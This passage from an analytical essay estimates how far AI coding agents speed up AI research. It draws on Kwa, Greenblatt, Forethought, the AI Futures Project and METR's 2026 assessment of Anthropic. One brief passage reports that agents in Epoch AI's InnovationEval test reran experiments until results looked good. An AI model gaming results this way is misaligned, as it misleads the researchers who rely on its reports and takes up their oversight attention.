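Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much research effort rises with each small gain in AI capability, which doesn't require estimating σ. On their rough figures, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, raised research effort by at least 15%. The fourfold uplift in Anthropic's staff survey, which they consider very likely too high, would imply a gain of only about 9% a point since early 2025. In future, the gain per point could rise as AI becomes able to do more of the work, or fall as labs run short of compute, and σ determines how quickly a shortage would reduce the gain.

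Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the existing data and assumptions are less reliable than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way forward. The most direct experiment would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this would be expensive, and suggest using AI agents in place of people. An even cheaper option is for a lab to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, or with both. The third answer shows how much of any shortfall from doubled progress comes from diminishing returns in general.

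A survey about doubling labour might not distinguish these cases, though, because twice the labour gives a speed-up of 1.41 under Cobb–Douglas and 1.33 at ρ = −1, and no manager can guess that precisely. With a hundred times the labour, the speed-ups are 10 and 2. Labs can't hire a hundred times as many people to test this, but they can run a hundred times as many agents, or let the agents think for much longer. They would have to keep the chips that run the agents separate from the experiment budget, and allow for agents duplicating each other's work.

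Such a test would not show which kind of compute matters. A lab could investigate this by giving two groups the same total compute but allowing only one to run large experiments. If the group limited to small experiments found equally good improvements, and these held up in a large model, near-frontier experiments would matter less than Whitfill and Wu assume in their second version. Records of how labs have divided their compute between small and large experiments over several years would also help, since the recorded ratios would replace the fixed ratio of one third.

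Labs may already have some of the evidence in their accounts. AI labour and experiments now compete for the same chips, so how a lab divides its chips when agents become cheaper relative to experiments is evidence about σ. The agents' share should rise if the two are substitutes and fall if they are complements. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That looks like substitution, but the agents also became able to do work they couldn't do before, and the share may have started close to zero. Changes in the share would be more informative over a period in which agents got cheaper without getting much better.

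## How much faster research would go if engineers were automated

Faster coding loses part of its effect at each step from serial uplift to algorithmic progress to overall progress. Anthropic has published a figure that can be used to trace this loss through every step.

### From more code to serial uplift

According to Anthropic's June report, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged lines.

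Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what serial uplift this implies if a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. He assumes that AI has sped up nothing except coding, and that code and other research work combine by the Cobb–Douglas formula. Then

U = M^β

U is the serial uplift, M is the growth in code output and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83. The extra code would be worth as much as everyone doing all their work 2.8 times as fast.

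The uplift depends heavily on the assumption that coding takes up half of researchers' time, which is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable. The uplift would be 2.0 if coding took up a third of their time and 3.5 if it took up 60%.

Surprisingly, it matters much less how easily code can replace other kinds of research work. Kwa repeated the calculation with the more general CES formula:

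| Elasticity of substitution between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Serial uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 0.7 | 12.5 | 32% | 2.80 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

This is because researchers choose how to spend their time. If code is a poor substitute for other work (an elasticity of 0.5), they spend less time coding as it gets faster. Producing eight times as much code would then require each hour of coding to be 23 times as productive, which frees a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute (an elasticity of 2), they spend nearly all their time on it, and a fivefold speed-up is enough to explain the same output. Both cases imply the same overall uplift when code output grows about 7.4-fold, which is very close to the observed figure.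 If code output had grown fiftyfold, the implied uplift would be 3.7 with an elasticity of 0.5 and 13.5 with an elasticity of 2.

Kwa also uses the eightfold rise to argue that code and other work can't be strong complements. If the elasticity were zero, code output could at most double, because researchers would gain nothing by writing more. This assumes that researchers spend their time where it helps research most. Someone who is confident that code can't replace much else could reject that assumption and conclude that Anthropic's staff now write too much code.

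### Wordy code and barely useful code

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason is that AI may use more lines of code to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten programmers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by Kwa's central estimate of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4-fold, and the simple formula then gives an uplift of 2.1.

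Kwa doubts that wordier code explains much more than a factor of two in the increase. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the spring. AI already wrote most of the code by late 2025, and the newer models don't seem much wordier. His argument is reasonable, though he admits that people who no longer have time to read the code may let it grow longer.

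A second problem is code that nobody would have written by hand. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to diagram how a project's tasks depend on each other, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Kwa suggests that such code might be worth 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code. It can't be worth much less if people use their time sensibly. Someone who spends an hour on code that would have taken 25 hours by hand must think the result is worth at least an hour of other work, or 4% of the hand-coding time.

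But people may not use their time sensibly. In the METR trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Inexperience with the tools explains some of that error, but coding with an agent can also be more fun than the work it replaces. The eightfold figure also covers everyone who merges code, including people who build products and don't do research.

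AI may also speed up routine code much more than code where mistakes have serious consequences. When Kwa's model allows for this, it gives an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7, before correcting for wordiness. His overall estimate is about 2.5, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree. A modest combination of these problems would lower that estimate. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of what remains after correcting for that is worthless, useful output has grown 2.7-fold and the uplift is 1.6.

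Other estimates from 2026 mostly fall between these two. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers said AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they remembered how badly people had judged their own speed in the earlier trial. If AI also made work other than coding 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's estimated uplift of 2.83 would rise to 3.2.

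### From serial uplift to overall progress

Greenblatt supplies the other two steps in the Redwood Research essay of April 2026. His formula for the first is

speed-up of algorithmic progress = (serial uplift)^0.55 · (growth in experiment compute)^0.45

This is the Cobb–Douglas formula with a weight of 0.55 on labour, and he thinks it is roughly right for changes of less than about thirtyfold. If compute is held fixed to isolate the effect of AI labour, Kwa's uplift of 2.83 makes algorithmic progress 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times as fast.

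The last step is to apply the two-thirds rule, because AI labour doesn't speed up the growth of training compute. Two thirds of 1.77 plus one third is 1.51, so eight times as much code makes overall progress about 1.5 times as fast, even if every line is as good as before. With the lower uplift of 1.6, overall progress is only 1.2 times as fast.

In Anthropic's March 2026 staff survey, the median of 130 respondents said they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. If that were a serial uplift of 4, the same steps would give algorithmic progress about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower than 4.

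Greenblatt isn't sure of his exponents. He considers 0.7 or 0.3 for labour somewhat plausible, with compute making up the rest, and the choice makes an enormous difference to the uplift a lab would need to double its overall progress:

| Exponent on labour | Overall speed-up at 2.8x uplift | Overall speed-up at 4x uplift | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
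| 0.55 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 21 |

Kwa uses the same exponent of 0.55 but gives a lower threshold of about 3.5, which is the uplift needed to double algorithmic progress. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration concerns overall progress, so 5.3 is the right comparison.

As Greenblatt understands it, the AI Futures Project's model requires an uplift of about 8 to double overall progress. In his formula, that would correspond to an exponent of 0.44, well within his range. Anthropic gave a much higher figure in April 2026, writing that doubling overall progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". If the observed uplift was 4, the required uplift would be about 40, which implies an exponent of only 0.25. Greenblatt was very sceptical, and by his formula an uplift of 40 would make overall progress more than five times as fast.

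The statement is easier to defend if Anthropic privately believed that the real serial uplift was much lower than its survey suggested. If the uplift was 1.5, for example, ten times that is 15, which implies an exponent of 0.34. But Anthropic didn't publish its method, and a threshold of 40 is hard to reconcile with the doubling of progress it measured later in 2026, unless extra compute caused most of the doubling.

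### Automating engineers and nobody else

The calculation so far covers engineers who work with AI. For AI that replaces them, the AI Futures Project uses a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading lab would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, expects coding to be about 20 times as fast at that point. The group's full model gives 32 times, which he thinks is a little high because the AI could do every coding task but would do some less efficiently than people.

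How much a twentyfold speed-up in engineering would accelerate research depends on what else limits the lab. The table extends Greenblatt's formula by splitting labour into engineering and judgement, each with its own weight. The resource with the largest weight limits research most at the margin. The first three rows use invented weights. The last splits Greenblatt's weight for labour equally between engineering and judgement, as Kwa does.

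| Marginal limit | Weights of engineering, compute and judgement | Algorithmic progress, engineering 20x | Overall progress, engineering 20x | Overall progress, all research labour 20x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering time | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Compute | 0.25, 0.50, 0.25 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Senior judgement | 0.25, 0.25, 0.50 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Compute (Greenblatt and Kwa) | 0.275, 0.45, 0.275 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

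If engineering is the marginal limit, automating it more than triples the pace of overall progress. If compute or judgement is the limit, the pace less than doubles, and the gain is the same in both cases. Those two cases differ only when AI takes over the judgement as well (last column). A lab short of judgement then gains twice as much as a lab short of compute.

These figures assume that extra engineering can partly make up for shortages of other resources. If instead every idea has to pass through engineering, experiments and decisions in turn, Amdahl's law applies and the gains are much smaller. Research then goes 1.6 times as fast if engineering takes half the time, and 1.2 times as fast if it takes a quarter. Ruthenis's guess that AI would at most double the pace of research looks sensible in most of these cases. It looks too low only if engineering is the main limit and can replace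 other resources fairly well.

### When coding might be automated

Kokotajlo thinks AI made coding about twice as fast in mid-2026 and that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. To reach a 20-fold speed-up, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which would be in 2028. If the current speed-up is really 4-fold, it would take 13 months.

Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is far below the eightfold speed-up that Kwa's simplest case implies for an hour of coding, mainly because Kwa was counting lines of code and Kokotajlo was estimating how much those lines help. If 2 is right, the same calculation gives an overall speed-up of only 1.14, close to Greenblatt's guess of 1.15 to 1.2 from the spring.

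The doubling time is the least reliable number. Anthropic's survey results rose from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 about seven months later, which would mean a doubling every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens this to about three and a half months because Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo lengthens it again to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who see slower growth. If staff exaggerate more as the tools get more impressive, even five months is too short.

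The group gets similar dates by extrapolating AI companies' revenue and the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo finds the agreement reassuring, though the same people chose the inputs to all three methods. Another forecaster in the group gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows the work down.

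### Where the limit moves next

How well code replaces other work (the elasticity of substitution) barely affects Kwa's estimate of today's uplift, but it does affect the value of any further speed-up. If the elasticity is 1, making coding twice as fast again raises the uplift by 41%. If it is 0.5, researchers already spend only a sixth of their time coding, so another doubling raises the uplift by 11%, and the uplift can never exceed 4, however fast coding becomes. By Greenblatt's central formula, a lab needs an uplift of 5.3 to double its overall progress, so in that case faster coding alone could not achieve it.

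More chips would soon speed up research more than faster coding would. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which raises research effort 1.6-fold by Greenblatt's formula. Doubling coding speed raises it about 1.2-fold, even in the favourable case. Compute would then be the marginal limit unless AI also got much better at choosing how to use it.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the automation of AI research into stages. The second begins once an Automated Coder exists, and progress then depends mostly on how good AI's research judgement already is and how quickly it improves. That stage ends when an AI's judgement matches the best human researcher's, after which people are no longer needed for the research. In the third stage, AI systems improve themselves without human help.

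The model may underestimate how much automating engineers would speed up research. Eli Lifland, who works on the model, points out that it doesn't account for labs switching to research that needs less compute.

Agents' unreliable reasoning and poor alignment could also become a problem before coding is fully automated. One of the group's forecasters suggests that these may hold agents back more than any lack of technical skill. An agent that reruns an experiment until the result looks good, as two models did in Epoch AI's InnovationEval test, takes up human attention however fast it codes. If labs can't improve agents' honesty as quickly as their coding skill, the uplift trend will slow.

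### If AI did all the research

Estimates for full automation are much higher, partly because full automation would remove the shortage of judgement and partly because the estimates assume far more labour. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) compares several estimates of the initial speed-up in algorithmic progress. It uses the scenario from Forethought's 2024 interviews, in which each researcher has 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast. The table also includes two figures from AI 2027, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

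| Source of the estimate | Speed-up of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|
| AI 2027, for a superhuman coder | 5 |
| Researchers' direct guesses | 10 |
| A Cobb–Douglas formula | 15 |
| Researchers' guesses about losing compute | 21 |
| Researchers' guesses about separate sources of gain | 28 |
| AI 2027, for a superhuman researcher | 417 |

Forethought's formula gives labour and compute equal weight, so making every researcher think 30 times as fast speeds up progress by the square root of 30, or about 5.5 times. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds it up by only 2.8 times, because of the penalty for working in parallel. Together, the two changes make progress about 15 times as fast.

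The direct guesses come from Forethought's five interviewees, whose average was a fivefold speed-up of overall progress. Forethought converted this into a speed-up of algorithmic progress by assuming that algorithms contribute half of overall progress. Using the two-thirds rule instead would give a sevenfold speed-up.

AI 2027's superhuman coder matches a lab's best programmer and works 30 times as fast, and the lab runs 30 copies for every human coder. If 30 copies are worth about five and a half times as much as one, coding goes roughly 160 times as fast. The Greenblatt and Kwa weights in the earlier table then give a research speed-up of 4.1, fairly close to AI 2027's figure of 5.

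Greenblatt and AI 2027 disagree about automating researchers. Under Greenblatt's formula, making algorithmic progress 417 times as fast on fixed compute would take a serial uplift of nearly 60,000, far outside the range in which he trusts the formula. AI 2027 reaches 417 by assuming that every AI copy has the judgement of the best human researcher and so learns much more from each experiment. That could be true, but no lab has ever had even a hundred such researchers, so the 417 figure is close to pure speculation.

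Forethought settled on a speed-up of 2 to 32 times for fully automated research, with a median of 8. This is lower than most of its estimates because it expects weaker AI systems to have already found many of the easy improvements by then. Under the two-thirds rule, a speed-up of 8 makes overall progress about 5.7 times as fast, which is three times the pace for automated engineers in the table's last row.

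Forecasts of when this might happen differ by several years. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Kwa's model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), gives a median date of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research. The model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model, and its assumptions are deliberately conservative. Research output still grows 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035 in most of its simulations.

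### Ideas that get harder to find

All the speed-ups above apply just after engineers are automated, and they fade if each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that labs' research effort has tripled every year, and they use an older estimate that algorithmic efficiency also tripled every year. By these estimates, labs have needed three times the effort each year to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

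Suppose the eightfold rise in code was a one-off that raised research effort 1.77-fold, and effort then kept tripling every year. In the simplest model of this kind, algorithmic progress is 77% faster at first, 34% faster after six months, 17% faster after a year and 5% faster after two years. The lab ends up about six months ahead, because that is how long its effort would have taken to grow 1.77-fold anyway. Automating engineers entirely, with the weights in the table's last row, would put it nine months ahead.

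In the AI 2027 timelines model, a permanent twofold uplift implicitly doubled the rate of improvement for ever. The AI Futures Project corrected this error and lowered its estimates of the early uplift, which together delayed its forecast for a superhuman coder by about two years. Adding experiment compute to the model delayed the forecast by another year.

Kwa's projection needs the same correction. He calculates that if compute grows eightfold in two years and serial uplift reaches 3.5, AI research would go 5.1 times as fast. The 5.1 figure measures growth in research effort, and much of that growth would go into offsetting the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, as most of the growth in effort already does.

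Gains can also run out in one area while other areas barely improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity, which can at most become twice as efficient. They also describe a process with two parts that each use half of the total resources today. If AI improves only one part, the whole process can never become more than twice as efficient. AI engineers are likely to make the fastest progress on problems with quick, clear tests, so they may produce rapid gains there and then stall.

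A one-off gain is the wrong model if AI keeps improving, because each better model adds more research effort. Whether that outruns the growing difficulty depends on a number that Forethought calls r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below. In Forethought's model, the time for each doubling of efficiency changes by a factor of

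2^(p · (1/r − 1))

where p, about 0.3, measures how much the pace rises when more researchers work in parallel. Forethought's median for r is 1.2, so each doubling initially takes about 3% less time than the one before. With the median speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes 11 days instead of three months. The acceleration ends after about six doublings on these settings, because r falls as software approaches the limits of what is possible. Forethought concludes that there is about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of overall progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten.

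Forethought reaches its median r of 1.2 through a series of adjustments. It starts from 1.4, the historical figure for image recognition, and doubles it because more efficient training also makes AI researchers more capable. It raises the result again for improvements made after the main training run. It then lowers the estimate because compute is fixed, because there is no new hardware on which to find new methods, and because returns worsen over time. The evidence for the first adjustment, the doubling, comes from small machine learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without that adjustment, r would be about 0.6, and each doubling would take 15% longer than the last.

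## The acceleration measured at Anthropic in 2026

The forecasts so far start with a guess about how much AI helps researchers and use it to estimate the pace of progress. In the autumn of 2026, METR instead measured how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, then tried to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, invited METR to examine its internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen staff and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR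 took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

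Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

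An index like this can miss improvements that matter to research. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2, an internal Anthropic model, was only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for the best earlier model.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. If the 80% applies to the extra speed, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

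Outsiders can't check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which would show how much engineering, compute and judgement each contributed. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion.

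### Anthropic's changing account

Anthropic's public statements changed considerably in seven months. In April, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview acknowledged that the model's gains were above the previous trend, but attributed them to factors other than AI-accelerated research. Anthropic concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that the model didn't cross its threshold of compressing two years of progress into one.

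By summer Anthropic was describing a large gain in engineering. In June it wrote that "perspiration", a reference to Edison's line about genius, was increasingly automated. But The Decoder reports that the company also said it was unclear whether today's training methods could give a model the judgement that major new ideas require.

By its August risk report, Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, though not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It had also become less confident in this assessment, because models were doing so well on its most concrete tests that the tests no longer measured improvements.

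METR also read a private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. From numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

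In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. It also thinks these models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports two more estimates from Anthropic's system cards: at least 1.5 for Opus 5.5 in late September, and about 1.7 for a Haiku model. By early November, Anthropic had stated in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Although the measured 1.9 is slightly below 2, with a wide interval on either side, her reading is reasonable because the policy also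 counts progress that Anthropic expects.

The April statement may have been correct when Anthropic made it. Mythos Preview belonged to a new, larger family of models, and METR agrees that the acceleration began partly for reasons other than AI. The August wording is harder to defend, because Anthropic gave the public a firmer answer than it had written down privately.

### Other explanations for the steeper trend

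The most interesting rival explanation is that Anthropic's pace doubled because of a change in training method that OpenAI had made earlier. In a note on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that the frontier of the public Epoch index also began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. Nearly all of that change came from OpenAI, which had begun using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models that reason step by step. Anthropic's trend showed no such break until late 2025. Each company therefore seems to have doubled its pace once, at different times. Coding agents can't explain OpenAI's doubling, because they weren't good enough in 2024.

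OpenAI's reports strengthen this objection, because they describe coding agents that already do much of the troubleshooting and use a fast-growing share of the research compute. If agents are enough to double a lab's pace, OpenAI should by now show a second break in its trend, but nostalgebraist sees only one. It may be too early to tell, because the data are sparse, OpenAI's heaviest use of agents is recent, and its best models may not be public.

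METR's finding on training compute counts somewhat against the rival explanation, since scaling up reinforcement learning takes a lot of chips. But a lab could move chips to reinforcement learning from other kinds of training without its total training compute growing any faster.

Alternatively, METR's single line may cover two separate changes. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the AECI chart in several ways and found that the points also fit a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The jump could come from the model's size. METR's analysis counts against a jump with no lasting change in slope, but a jump followed by a steeper slope is still plausible. In that case, AI would account for less of the acceleration.

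If a one-off change of method caused the acceleration, the steeper line should eventually flatten as the method's easy gains run out. If AI is the cause, the line should stay as steep or get steeper as each model helps more with the next. About a year of data is too little to tell which explanation is right, so for now the case for AI as the main cause depends heavily on trust in METR.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

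Cotra takes METR's findings as given and works backwards to the help that researchers must be getting. Her argument has four steps, each with its own assumption:

1. AI has roughly doubled overall progress. This assumes that METR is right about the cause, and that a point on the index represents the same proportional gain in effective compute now as it did in 2024.
2. Algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than that, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times, because training compute kept growing at its old pace. The lower figure follows from the two-thirds rule, and the higher from giving algorithms half the credit for progress. Cotra widens the range to between 2 and 3, since neither the acceleration nor AI's share of it is certain.
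3. Labour must have sped up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. This assumes a Cobb–Douglas formula in which labour and experiment compute matter equally, and experiment compute has grown no faster than before.
4. The uplift must by now be higher still, maybe 10 times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. This assumes that hiring and compute have continued at their old rates, so that AI has to supply all the extra effort.

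She means serial uplift. With the usual square-root penalty for parallel work, the company would need a hundred times as many staff to get the same effect.

The first three steps are easy to repeat with other measurements. The table uses the two-thirds rule and equal weights, and leaves out the fourth step.

| Overall acceleration | Where the figure comes from | Algorithmic progress | Labour uplift, if AI caused all of it | Labour uplift, if AI caused 80% |
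|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | All developers' models | 1.60 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 1.63 | dprkay's slope after a jump | 1.95 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 1.9 | METR's main estimate | 2.35 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| 2.8 | Top of METR's interval | 3.70 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Squaring turns a moderate disagreement about the index into a very large one about labour. The measurement is compatible with an uplift of 2 or 14, and Cotra herself writes that a figure well above or below 10 is plausible.

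### What staff say about their own speed

Cotra found some support in informal reports from Anthropic staff, who estimated their uplift from internal models at about 12x. Estimates in the company's earlier surveys were much lower. One system card reported a median of 2x and a mean above 3x among heavy users, according to the forum user wunan, who at first thought the numbers were inflated. The average in the March 2026 survey was about 4x.

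METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 risk report and found that the staff survey behind it provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the questions needed reframing, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR accepted the report's conclusion that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but mostly because of other evidence.

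Its doubts about self-reports go back to its own trial, in which experienced open-source programmers worked more slowly with AI but believed they worked faster. The trial used tools from February to June 2025, which were far weaker than today's, so the slowdown is almost no evidence of how AI affects the speed of work at Anthropic in late 2026. The programmers' misjudgement is still relevant, because better tools don't obviously make people better at judging their own speed.

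METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial's results are unreliable. Many programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do even some of their tasks without AI. AI probably helps these programmers most, so the trial would tend to underestimate its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and it couldn't properly measure how long people spent on a task when they ran several agents at once.

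People in the first trial therefore overestimated their gains, while the second trial's estimate was probably too low. Like the programmers who refused, hardly any of Anthropic's staff still do comparable work without AI. They have to compare their current pace with their memory of how long things used to take, for work they might never have attempted without AI.

The answers also depend on whether people are estimating speed or value. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, so the gain in value was between a fifth and a half of the gain in speed. If Anthropic's figure of 12 refers to speed and the same ratio holds, staff would be producing 3.2 to 6.5 times as much value. This range is only illustrative, but it falls in the middle of the table above. The staff reports are decent evidence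 that the uplift grew between spring and autumn, but poor evidence that it is now 12.

### Research compute as the other cause

Cotra's fourth step may require a larger uplift from AI labour than anyone reports. In the rough model of the last section, efficiency and the effort behind it both tripled every year. In that model, keeping algorithmic progress at 2.5 times its old pace requires an uplift of 6.3 at first, about 14 after three months and about 32 after six. Perhaps ideas aren't getting harder to find that quickly, AI's contribution became large only recently, or something besides labour has also grown.

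Tadepalli argues that growth in the compute used for research has sped up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but he points out that this finding doesn't cover research compute. He starts from Greenblatt's formula, which has exponents of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on research compute.

Under this formula, the value of an extra chip depends only on the amount of labour per chip. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the price of chips stays the same, extra chips are worth more than they cost until research compute has also grown K-fold. A sensible lab would therefore expand its research compute K-fold, and progress would be K^0.55 · K^0.45 = K times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of the gain and compute 45%. Splitting the 80% that METR credits to AI in the same proportions attributes 44% directly to AI labour and 36% to research compute, with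 the remaining 20% unexplained.

The argument assumes that Anthropic could get more chips without paying more for each. If it couldn't, research compute would have grown by less, say by K^x with x below 1, and AI's share of the joint gain would be

0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45x)

The last column of the table shows the labour uplift that would make algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast, without accounting for ideas becoming harder to find.

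| x | AI's share of the joint gain | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no extra compute) | 100% | 5.3 |
| 0.3 | 80% | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 71% | 3.3 |
| 1 (compute keeps up fully) | 55% | 2.5 |

Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of an extra chip rises about 2.5-fold each time research compute doubles. If labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold. Another objection is that Anthropic may have been slow to move its chips. Tadepalli replies that, for this objection to hold, Anthropic would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year, and he would be "shocked" if labs weren't thinking about this every month. AI would also deserve more credit if labour counted for 90% of research and compute for 10%, but he thinks Epoch AI's figures make that unlikely, since labs spend less on staff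 than on research compute.

If he is right, the numbers are much more consistent. An uplift of 2.5 would be enough to explain the faster algorithmic progress, with no need to assume an uplift of 10. It would also fit Kwa's conclusion from Anthropic's code output that coding agents alone had more than doubled what researchers get done.

Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what a sensible lab would do, not from any record of what Anthropic did, which is the weak point of the explanation. Research compute can explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than before, and the public figures don't show that it did. Josh You finds that Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI's figures for 2025, about $6.8 billion for research and customers together, are close to that trend. Since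 then, serving customers has probably taken a rising share, and chips have become more expensive. Anthropic could still have moved compute into experiments from elsewhere, but it would have needed to move a great deal to put research compute 2.5 times above its previous trend.

The dispute is also partly about what "due to AI" means. In Tadepalli's account, the lab buys the extra chips because AI has made them more useful. Without AI labour, Anthropic would lose the contributions of both the labour and the extra chips, so METR's 80% could be right if the question is what would happen without AI tools. Tadepalli's 44% is an estimate of what AI labour would have achieved if compute had stayed on its old path. That question may matter more to a regulator, and he concludes that limits on research compute would slow progress more than METR's figure suggests.

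Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing more data. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how much of their research AI performs, how they allocate compute and how well people oversee the agents, and it includes a first snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Compute allocation figures going back to before October 2025 would show whether the amount used for research rose above its trend.

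### What holds Anthropic back now

One researcher METR interviewed described the team as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". This is one person's view, but it agrees with what OpenAI reports and with the trend in earlier interviews. Ordinary engineering was probably the marginal limit for many researchers in 2024, but it no longer seems to be at Anthropic.

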